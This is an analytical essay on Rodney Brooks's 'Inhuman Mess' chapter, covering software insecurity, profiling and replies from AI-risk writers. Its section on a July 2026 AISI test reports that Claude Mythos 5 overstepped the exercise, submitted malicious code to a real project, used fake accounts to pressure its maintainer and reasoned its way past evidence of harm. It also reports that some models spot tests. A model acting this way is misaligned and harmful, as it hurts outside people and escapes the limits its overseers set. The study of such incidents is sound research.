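# Rodney Brooks's "Inhuman Mess" argument: insecure software and superintelligence as dangers

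## What Brooks's chapter argues, and what it leaves out

"The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into" is a short essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the dangers of ordinary computing. It is the sixth chapter of John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), an anthology of twenty-five essays on artificial intelligence (AI). Brooks argues that two developments threaten society. The first is that programmers have written software hastily and without standards of correctness, which leaves much of what people depend on open to attack. The second is that continuously running programs now gather information about their users, which companies exploit for profit and some governments use to suppress dissent.

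Brooks, an Australian, directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its successor until 2007. He co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics, which built factory robots that could work safely beside people.

Brockman is a literary agent and the founder of Edge.org, a website for discussion among scientists. His anthology grew out of meetings that began in September 2016 in Washington, Connecticut, and its common reference point is Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Wiener was an MIT mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the science of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1950 book explained that science to general readers and warned them about what decision-making machines might do to society. Brockman let each contributor decide whether to mention Wiener. The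 anthology's manuscript was titled *Deep Thinking*. The House Oversight Committee of the US Congress has since released it, and Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025) reproduces its text.

Several of the other essays concern machines far more capable than those of 2019 and share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Superintelligence is a machine intellect that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Several contributors use "the control problem" to mean the wider difficulty of keeping such a system under human direction. Brooks uses none of these terms, but they matter to his chapter because the book's publicity places it in a debate about them.

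### What Wiener missed

Brooks opens by saying that the tools and metaphors of scientists' own fields limit what they can see outside them, and he guesses that he is no exception. Wiener's tools came from physics. He described the world in continuous quantities, such as speed or voltage, which can take any value within a range, and his best-known innovations came out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. That work gave the design of physical machines a rigorous mathematical basis. Brooks calls control theory, the discipline that followed, indispensable, but he thinks it is a poor guide to computers and living cells.

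Computers are based on the work of two other mathematicians, Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who both worked with finite alphabets of symbols instead of continuous quantities. In a 1936 paper, Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each problem needed its own machine, but the paper also introduced a universal machine, which could read the instructions for any computation from the same tape that held the input. Brooks mistakenly credits this advance to later researchers. Von Neumann proposed a similar arrangement for real hardware in 1945. A von Neumann architecture keeps instructions and data in the same memory, whereas a Harvard architecture gives each its own. The great majority of chips in laptops, phones and data centres use the von Neumann architecture.

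Brooks also discusses a third piece of work, von Neumann's 1940s design for an abstract machine that could reproduce itself. The machine was a pattern on an infinite grid, written in an alphabet of twenty-nine symbols. The pattern contained a kind of tape, which the machine used twice when reproducing, once as instructions for building the new machine and once as text to copy into it. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. The parallel supports Brooks's later point that, in a system that treats strings of symbols as instructions, a short foreign string can take control of something much larger, as a virus does in a cell. Wiener's physics of smoothly varying quantities would not lead anyone to expect this.

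Wiener foresaw some of the social consequences. He expected computing machines to bring a further industrial revolution, after those of steam and electricity, and feared that it would reduce office workers as well as factory workers to cogs. Brooks agrees that much of this has happened, but he argues that Wiener's view of computation kept him from seeing "just how bad things might get", and that the present situation may be "much more pernicious than even his worst imagined fears".

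Brooks's account of Wiener may be a little harsh as history. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, points out that the 1950 first edition and the 1954 revision differ a good deal. In the first edition, Wiener protested against "this inhuman use of human beings" and warned of the "purely selfish exploitation" of machines. He organised the revision around the statistical physics of Willard Gibbs, and the result was more philosophical and less political. Brooks seems to follow the revision, since he mentions Gibbs and thermodynamics in his summary. Wiener's position in the first edition is closer to Brooks's own complaint about exploitation than Brooks suggests.

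The argument depends little on this history, which explains why an earlier generation failed to foresee certain dangers but is not evidence that the dangers are real. Brooks makes the same criticism of Turing and von Neumann, who both died in the 1950s. They thought of a computation as a function that takes one whole number and returns another, since any string of symbols can be encoded as a number. Neither foresaw how fast computing power would grow, how far computers would spread, or the two developments that, in Brooks's words, each pose "a great threat to human society".

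### Software without standards of correctness

For about fifty years, the capability of computers doubled roughly every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Brooks argues that software producers, racing to use each doubling before the next one came, abandoned the care and certification that are normal in other branches of engineering. The resulting software was quick to write and prone to failure, and it is full of vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make software do what its owner did not intend. Brooks gives the example of the buffer overrun, in which an input too long for the space set aside for it overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker insert their own instructions.

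The second half of this step is that people depend heavily on faulty software, which makes its flaws more than a nuisance. Brooks lists electricity and gas, roads, cars, trains, airplanes, banking, mortgages, retirement accounts, home security, news and voting systems. All of these run on computers, and he considers all of them vulnerable to freelance criminals and hostile states. He doesn't expect the problem to be fixed soon.

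Brooks's reasoning is easy to follow, but he cites no incident, rate of attack or estimate of losses. To steal an election through a vulnerability in a voting machine, someone has to find the vulnerability, want to use it, and get past any other safeguards. His conclusion that the threat to society is great therefore depends on facts about attackers and defenders that he leaves out. Even if he is right about careless programming, he doesn't show how often it leads to disaster.

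### Programs that keep state

The other development concerns software that works exactly as its maker wishes. A program that keeps state stays running and remembers earlier requests, so it can draw inferences about its user. Brooks uses a web browser to explain the idea.

Under the older conception, the user requests page A, then page B, and the browser returns each one. Each answer depends only on the request, and the transaction leaves no trace afterward. In the newer version, the user makes the same requests and gets the same pages, but the browser secretly records the user's request for page A. When the request for page B arrives, the browser detects a correlation between the contents of the two pages, updates a model of the user, and sends the model to the company that produced the browser.

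The old browser returns the page the user requests and stops. The new one returns the same page but also adds each request to a stored record, so the user cannot tell from the pages which kind of browser is running. If a user requests a page describing the symptoms of an illness and another listing the clinics in a certain town, neither request reveals much by itself, but together they suggest that the user is ill and roughly where the user lives.

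Brooks overstates the theoretical break when he writes that computation has gone beyond functions. The new browser still computes a function, one that takes the whole history of requests as its input. This weakens his argument only a little, because the danger comes from who holds the history and what they do with it. Memory is harmless in itself, and a bank that kept no record of earlier transactions would be useless. Brooks objects because the recording is secret and the model goes to someone whose interests differ from the user's.

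Brooks then moves from a single browser to data combined across many services. Companies can match people's web searches with their social media posts, their payments on another platform, the time they linger on an advertisement, and the routes their phones record as they walk or drive. The combined records support inferences that no single service could have drawn. Brooks calls this "a whole new loss of privacy". He says many West Coast companies then made their great leap by selling these inferences without people's knowing permission. In some other countries, the government correlates the data to suppress dissent.

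Brooks partly concedes that users agreed to all this, since they enter the terms-of-use contracts willingly and crave the services they get in return. But he argues that they have no inkling of what the contracts contain, and would never give up the same rights if another person asked for them face to face. Whether profiling counts as exploitation then depends on whether consent without understanding is consent, and Brooks assumes it is not. Readers who think users know the bargain well enough, and accept it because the services are good, will find this part of the chapter much less alarming.

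Brooks treats insecurity and profiling as a single "mess", but they are different kinds of harm. When an attacker exploits a vulnerability, the software does something its owner did not intend, which usually harms both owner and user. When a company profiles its customers, the software benefits the owner in ways that harm the user. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. A browser with no vulnerabilities could still send its model of the user to the manufacturer, and an intruder could still shut down a power station through a control program that kept no records about anyone. Profiling does make insecurity more harmful, because attackers can steal whatever a company has gathered about its users.

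### Moral leadership

Brooks ends with a few lines on the way out, which he says will be a long-term project requiring engineering, legislation and moral leadership. He calls moral leadership "the first and biggest challenge". He proposes no particular law or technique and names no one who might lead. Putting moral leadership first does fit his diagnosis. If software is insecure because its makers were in a hurry, and exploitative because exploitation is profitable, then better tools will change little until people with influence decide to use them even when they lose something by it.

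The philosopher Evan Selinger (2019) discusses this part of the chapter in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, his review of the anthology for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He agrees with Brooks that Wiener could not have foreseen the commercial internet and that nobody should look to him for a plan to restrain Silicon Valley. But he adds that Wiener showed the virtue Brooks asks for. Wiener criticised corporations and the military, which hurt his career, and refused their money on ethical grounds. Brooks himself does not present Wiener as a moral example. Selinger also writes as though data-hungry companies alone made the mess, and does not discuss insecure software.

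Wiener's example is not entirely encouraging. Heims relates that Wiener's refusal to do military work offended or embarrassed most of his scientific colleagues, who treated him as an eccentric at best, while the partnership between government and science that he criticised continued at MIT and elsewhere. Selinger wants something firmer than a good example. Responding to another contributor's faith in rational argument, he calls for the moral courage to try new forms of governance and cites the bans on facial recognition software in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville. This is closer to a programme than anything Brooks offers, but it addresses only surveillance and would not protect a vulnerable power grid.

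### The missing comparison

Brooks argues that insecure and exploitative software is a serious danger, but not that it is a greater danger than superintelligence. He does not compare his two threats with any other, or with each other. In the manuscript text that Epstein Exposed reproduces, neither "superintelligence" nor "artificial intelligence" appears in his chapter.

Brooks comes close to ranking the dangers when he writes that the present situation may be more pernicious than Wiener's worst fears. But the sentence more naturally compares the abuses Wiener expected with those that came, because the only fears Brooks attributes to Wiener are of people who use and abuse one another through the organisations that computers make possible. Wiener also worried about learning machines whose decisions people would not accept, in a passage that Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the contributors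 most concerned about advanced AI, both quote. If Brooks had that fear in mind too, he would be suggesting that today's software may be worse than losing control to machines.

The expectation of a ranking comes more from the publisher's description of the paperback. Penguin Random House (2020) describes Russell, Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, as deeply concerned with the threat of AI, including the existential one. It then says that Brooks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Steven Pinker hold "a very different view". It does not explain that view, and a reader who then finds warnings about viruses and web browsers in Brooks's chapter can easily supply the missing comparison.

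Brockman's headnote to the chapter may add to the impression. He first quotes Brooks from 2002, looking forward to a time when people would accept robots as emotional machines and eventually grant them rights. He then introduces Brooks as taking "a somewhat more jaundiced, albeit narrower, view". The comparison is with Brooks's earlier self, and a chapter about insecure and exploitative software is narrower than his 2002 vision. Out of context, though, the phrase sounds like a contrast with the contributors who worry about superintelligence.

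Brooks has expressed doubts about superintelligence outside this chapter. In an interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he said that nobody had built anything "anywhere near as good as an insect" and that he was therefore "not afraid of superintelligence showing up anytime soon". Russell disputes Brooks's opinions in his own chapter of the anthology, but he takes them from an essay on Brooks's website about mistakes in predicting the future of AI, not from Brooks's chapter.

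Even in his remark to Ford, Brooks doesn't say which danger is greater. He only forecasts timing, and a distant danger can still be the greater one if it is large enough or takes long enough to prepare for. To rank insecure software and superintelligence, he would have to say how likely each danger is, how much damage it would do and how soon, and then defend a way of comparing a harm already under way with one that may never happen.

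## How insecure software is attacked, and whether it has been fixed

Brooks gives no evidence about how often attackers exploit careless programming, but others have collected a good deal. Their evidence supports his premise that much of the software people depend on is open to attack, but only partly supports his account of the cause. His prediction that "None of this will get fixed anytime soon" has held for software as a whole. The main exception is the kind of flaw he used as his example, which Google has almost eliminated from some of its new code.

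### How a buffer overrun works

A program often pauses one task to do another, and it stores the memory address where it should resume. Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes for a user's name, enough for eight ordinary characters, and the next eight bytes hold that address. If someone enters sixteen characters and the program copies them without checking the length, the first eight fill the name's space and the other eight replace the address.

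| Input | First eight bytes (name) | Next eight bytes (where to continue) |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | "Ann" | The correct address |
| Sixteen characters | Characters 1 to 8 | Characters 9 to 16, which the processor will use as an address |

If the extra characters are random, the program will almost certainly crash. But an attacker who chooses them carefully can control where the program continues. In the classic version of the attack, it continues at instructions that the attacker included in the same input. Brooks's description is slightly wrong. In the text that Epstein Exposed reproduces, he says the long input "overflows into where the instructions are stored", but it usually overwrites data that determine which instructions run next.

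Attackers were using buffer overruns long before Brooks wrote. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. The Morris worm got into some machines through a buffer overrun in a service that reported who was logged in. It then infected the same machines over and over until they slowed to a halt. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. A length check would have blocked only the buffer overrun, and the worm also spread by guessing passwords and through a debugging feature that administrators had left switched on in their mail software.

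### Whether shared memory is to blame

Brooks blames the von Neumann architecture, in which instructions and data share one memory. But a missing length check is enough to cause the overrun in the example above. The name and the address are both data, so the name could overwrite the address even if instructions had a separate memory. Shared memory matters at the next step, when the processor runs instructions that arrived as input.

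Since the early 2000s, mainstream processors have let an operating system mark areas of memory as non-executable, so the processor won't run anything stored there. This made it much harder for attackers to run code they had planted. They responded by overwriting addresses so that a program would run fragments of its own code in an order its programmers never intended. Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that an attacker could build almost any computation from such fragments. A year later, Aurélien Francillon and Claude Castelluccia used the method to plant their own code on small sensor devices with a Harvard architecture. Separating instructions from data makes attacks harder, but it doesn't make up for the missing check.

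Many intrusions don't depend on how memory is laid out. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% of the breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common starting point for the first time. Only 13% began with stolen passwords or other credentials, but Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, a password-management company with an interest in the matter.

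Software flaws also vary. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues types of programming error, ranks the most dangerous each year. In its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the top four are errors in websites and in checks on what users may do. Writing data outside the memory set aside for it comes fifth, and the classic buffer overrun eleventh. When MITRE counts only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, command injection comes first, two memory errors come second and third, and the most common website flaw drops from first to tenth. Attackers evidently value memory errors more than their overall frequency would suggest.

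In the most recent count of serious flaws, Google threat researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix was public. Memory errors made up roughly 35% of them. For years the usual estimate was about 70%, but that was a share of all vulnerabilities in large products written in older languages, so comparing the two percentages does not show that the problem has halved.

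Brooks's underlying idea, that computers can treat data as instructions, holds up better than his point about hardware. In an injection attack, someone types text into a form, and the program passes it to a database or operating system, which runs part of it as a command. This fits Brooks's comparison with a virus in a cell, but the confusion comes from how programmers combine pieces of text, so it would occur on any hardware. Attacks that use stolen passwords or missing permission checks do not fit the comparison.

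### Whether engineers abandoned care

Brooks's claim that software producers abandoned care and certification is too sweeping. Regulators in the United States and Europe expect software on airliners to follow the DO-178C standard. Where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and test each condition that can affect a decision.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. A kernel is the core program that controls access to the hardware. The proof rules out buffer overruns in the code it covers, which is about 8,700 lines long, and took about twenty person-years. At the same rate, an operating system of fifty million lines would have needed more than a hundred thousand person-years, which helps explain why nobody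 certified ordinary software in this way.

Both examples show that careful programming was possible during Brooks's race, and that people paid for it where failure was serious enough. Neither makes a whole system safe. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works and does not cover the applications that run on the kernel. Certification can also miss a bad design. Boeing's flight-control software for the 737 MAX largely worked as specified, but its design relied on a single sensor, and the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

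The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) largely agrees with Brooks about most commercial software. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes the agency's study of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, when most intrusions came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws. In CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have appeared in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of an "unforgivable" mistake, one that is well documented and trivial to exploit. CISA blames software companies' culture more than any technical obstacle, which is close to Brooks's view that moral leadership is needed first.

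Careless engineering also causes trouble without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike traced the failure to a component that tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty. As with a buffer overrun, a length check would have prevented the error.

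The outage supports Brooks's points about haste and dependence on computers, but it isn't evidence for the "vicious attacks" he expects. The same mistake can make software both fragile and insecure, but the two problems can need different remedies. CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by sending the update to a few thousand machines first. That precaution would do little against an attacker who already knows of a vulnerability and can choose when to use it.

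### What memory-safe languages have changed

A memory-safe language prevents most reads and writes outside the space a program was given. In the toy example, the program would reject the sixteen characters or stop, even if the programmer had forgotten to check their length. Much of the world's basic software was written in C and C++, which don't offer this protection. Rust, a newer language, offers it and is fast enough for the same jobs.

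Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages several years ago. Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024), and their absolute number fell too. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without first rewriting the old code.

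Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compares Rust directly with C and C++. The team had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust figure is fragile because it rests on a single flaw, and researchers have had less time to search the newer code. But even if they found fifty more flaws, the density would still be only about a hundredth of the C and C++ figure.

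The single flaw was a buffer overrun. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks in marked "unsafe" sections because an operating system sometimes has to handle memory directly. These sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The team caught the error before release, and a separate defence in Android's memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

Google's experience suggests that producers no longer have to give up care to gain speed, as Brooks assumes they did. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but this was not a controlled experiment, since engineers may choose Rust for different kinds of work.

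Android is the best evidence against Brooks's pessimism, but it is one product from a rich company that controls its own code. Other software makers have a lot of old C and C++ code, and Help Net Security notes that rewriting it can be expensive and take years. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent missing permission checks or stolen passwords, and attackers can move to whatever remains weak. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well down from 2021 and 2022, while business software and equipment reached a record 48%. They attribute the drop in browsers' share to better defences, but add that attackers may also have become harder to observe.

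### What rising counts show

Researchers give most publicly known vulnerabilities an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

The surge in these figures shows that software already contained many undiscovered flaws, which supports Brooks's premise that producers released a great deal of faulty software. It does not mean that software became twice as insecure in a year. If researchers find twenty of a program's thousand flaws in one year and two hundred in the next, the program is no worse than before, and it is better if someone fixes what they found. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority" of the 2026 increase to searches with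 AI. Another reason, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock, is that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit matters more than the number that researchers find. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed steady. At that rate, the totals above give roughly 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026, so the number about doubles along with the total. Zero Day Clock objects to any such ratio because the rules for issuing CVE numbers affect the total but not how many flaws attackers exploit. The share could therefore stay level, or even fall, while the danger grew.

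Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google researchers saw an average of 10.5 vulnerabilities exploited each month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to eleven. Google counts far fewer cases than VulnCheck, and both counts depend on someone noticing an attack. Both show that exploitation has increased, though not as sharply as the number of discoveries might suggest.

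### Whether repairs keep up

Finding a flaw makes people safer only after someone writes a fix and users install it. Verizon's study found that organisations had become slower at installing fixes. They had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this to the growing number of vulnerabilities, and its data end before the surge of 2026. Some flaws stay useful to attackers for many years. SecurityWeek (2026) notes that in 2025 CISA added a 2007 flaw in Microsoft Office to the catalogue.

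Writing fixes has also become a bottleneck. Many maintainers are volunteers, and each report takes time to check. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have already forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Many researchers and companies search code with AI tools, and no single one is responsible for all the reports. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a programme called Glasswing that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. VulnCheck credits the company with 442 CVE numbers by 9 November 2026, which Cornelißen reports is about 0.5% of the year's total.

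Slow repair matters because attackers can start within a day. OpenEMR is a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers for more than 200 million patients. More than a hundred of its vulnerabilities became public in November 2026, including injection flaws and faulty access controls. VulnCheck put vulnerable copies online as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came within 24 hours of the CVE numbers appearing. Over the next 23 days the company recorded more than 1,000 attacks, some of which gave intruders the passwords to the database. We can't infer from attacks on decoys how many real clinics lost records, but a clinic that took Verizon's median of 43 days to install a fix would have been exposed for about six weeks after the attacks began.

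## Replies from the book's other contributors and from AI-risk writers

Brockman's contributors wrote their essays separately, so they disagree with Brooks's general views more than they respond to his chapter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the most direct reply, disputing one of Brooks's earlier claims and naming him in a footnote. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the anthology for Vox in 2019, treated the experts' disagreement as a problem in itself. Much of the disagreement concerns superintelligence, which Brooks discusses only in other writings.

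### Why Brooks does not fear superintelligence

Brooks made his case most fully in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), an essay on his website. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, and says he would never have worked on AI otherwise. But he believes it is much further away than most commentators think, and that they make predictable mistakes.

One mistake is to infer general competence from a single performance. We can assume that a person who says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee also knows whether anyone can eat a Frisbee. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could only produce the label. Another mistake is to assume that progress will continue at an exponential rate. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, when it reached 160 gigabytes. It then stopped doubling because customers could already carry all their music. Brooks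 regards the success of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, as an isolated event from which nobody should extrapolate.

He also expects plenty of warning. He thinks people will deal with grumpy and annoying machines, and then belligerent ones, before anyone builds a machine that wants to destroy humanity, and will adjust both the machines and the world around them along the way. New technology also spreads slowly through factories, some of which still ran software from 1990 when he wrote.

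In the same year, *IEEE Spectrum* asked Brooks whether he had qualms about machines with human-level intelligence. "No qualms at all," he answered. He expected such machines to take well over a hundred years, by which time the world would have changed too much for present worries to be useful. In 2018 he told journalists not to come back in ten years asking where the promised AGI was. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as denying that we are on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs.

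Some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. AI systems now find vulnerabilities in large programs faster than volunteers can check the reports, and an ordinary chatbot can answer his questions about Frisbees. He offered AI's failures at such tasks as signs of how far away superintelligence was. They no longer support his estimate, though this doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. His later remarks about jobs are harder to judge, since employers and regulators also affect how quickly machines replace people.

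### Understanding harm and caring about it

In the 2017 essay, Brooks quotes an unnamed researcher on a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into them. Brooks replies that no such machine could exist, because a program clever enough to "subvert human society" in pursuit of a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing people.

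The unnamed researcher is almost certainly Russell, since Brooks says the researcher keeps calling for mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. In his chapter, Russell quotes Brooks's reply as an example of the common objection that any machine intelligent enough to cause trouble will also be intelligent enough to have good objectives. He answers that intelligence doesn't supply objectives. Nobody can work out from a chessboard and its pieces that the aim is checkmate, because the same set is used for suicide chess, where players try to lose their pieces. A machine may therefore cause serious problems for people that don't count as problems under its own objectives.

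Pinker's own chapter of the anthology, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, mentions an example that helps distinguish understanding a consequence from having a reason to avoid it. Engineers tell a program to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. The program might understand the situation well enough to predict the flood perfectly, down to the number of houses. Whether the flood counts as a reason to keep the gates closed depends on the program's goal, and it doesn't count if the engineers mentioned only the water level.

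Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that, in the case Brooks describes, the best way to achieve the goals people set also causes those people problems. The problems must therefore involve things people value but left out of the goals. The machine can know all about these problems and still have no reason to avoid them.

This is a good answer to what Brooks wrote. His argument is reassuring only if a program that understands a harm also tends to avoid causing it, and he gives no reason to think so. But Russell's answer assumes that designers give a machine a fixed goal and nothing else. Developers train current AI models on vast amounts of human writing and then train them further to behave acceptably, so the models might acquire some concern for people along with the understanding. Pinker thinks that working out what someone means by an instruction is part of intelligence. If he is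 right, a very intelligent machine would be unlikely to flood the town by mistake.

Brooks and Russell also disagree about the remedy. Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would learn from what people do. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, since their trying to do so suggests that it is about to do something they don't want. Russell hopes to prove mathematically that such machines benefit people. Brooks calls provability "a vain hope", because large teams working for years cannot prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers.

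Brooks exaggerates a little, since the seL4 proof covers more than eight times that much code. But his doubt is reasonable, because such a proof needs a specification, and nobody has one for what people want. Russell's method is meant to work without a complete specification, but he concedes that people are irrational and inconsistent, which makes their preferences hard to infer from their behaviour.

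Brooks adds that people lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. But horses are stronger than people, not cleverer. Russell's comparison with gorillas is closer to the case of superintelligence, since humans threaten gorillas by being more capable, even if intelligence is hard to measure on one scale.

In a similar, earlier exchange, Brooks wrote in 2014 that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and dismissed worry about intentionally evil machines. Rob Bensinger replied in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Brooks and Searle on AI Volition and Timelines*, he argued that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious or malicious if it were very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. He also questioned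 Brooks's confidence about timing.

In his 2018 post on the origins of AI, Brooks described an unnamed institute near San Francisco, very probably Bensinger's, that works on the mathematics of making AGI safe. He counted 93 publications and talks since 2001, of which 36 only predicted when AGI would arrive, and said that nobody had used the rest in any application. This complaint doesn't answer Bensinger's argument, though it may be fair as a criticism of the institute's practical influence.

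### The Mythos 5 incident

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence on whether a capable program that recognises a harm will avoid it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

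In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the maintainer noticed and refused, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

While it worked, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tried to find out whether it had mistaken a real person for a simulated one or had carried on regardless of whether the person was real.

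During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then made versions with up to sixteen added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue the task from each version, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they gave it each version and asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed. They ran the continued task 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to sixteen pieces.

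After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But in the runs where it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 samples, even with all sixteen additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

These results count against the assumption Brooks needs, because the model went on attacking even though it could identify the harm when asked. Brooks could fairly object that an answer in a separate run doesn't show what the model understood during the attack, since the question itself may have drawn its attention to the harm. But if Mythos 5 did not understand the harm while it was attacking, then a program can deceive people and plan an intrusion without the understanding that Brooks says must accompany such abilities.

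The model doesn't fit Russell's description neatly either. A machine indifferent to harm wouldn't need excuses, but Mythos 5 produced many. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Some of its other arguments were circular. For instance, it reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that other routes were blocked, so the designers must have planted this target. The researchers compiled fifteen kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured continuing the attack.

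Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, though they say their evidence for this is indirect. If they are right, a model can have the relevant knowledge and some regard for people and still cause harm, because neither has enough influence on what it does. Better understanding alone would not fix that, which is a problem for Brooks's argument. But Russell's simple picture of a machine that only pursues a goal would not fully explain the harm either.

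The researchers found a similar gap between answers and behaviour in six of seven models, including two from OpenAI, when they asked whether the attack would harm a real person. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three, all from Anthropic. They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried.

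The newer Anthropic models may be better behaved or just better at recognising tests, since they identified the exercise as an alignment test much more often. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour, and studied only hacking exercises.

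Mythos 5 is also not a superintelligence. It attacked one software project, and one alert person stopped it. The incident tests an assumption in Brooks's argument but doesn't show that a program could subvert a society. It fits his expectations in one respect, because people encountered a troublesome machine well before a superintelligent one and changed their practice. Anthropic notes that AISI's hacking tests no longer include internet access as standard.

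### Tegmark and Tallinn on time and scale

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, writes in his chapter that some of the book's contributors wrongly think AGI is more than a century away. Brooks is in that group, judging by his answer to *IEEE Spectrum*. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark counts Brooks among the "techno-skeptics", who consider superhuman AI too distant to worry about.

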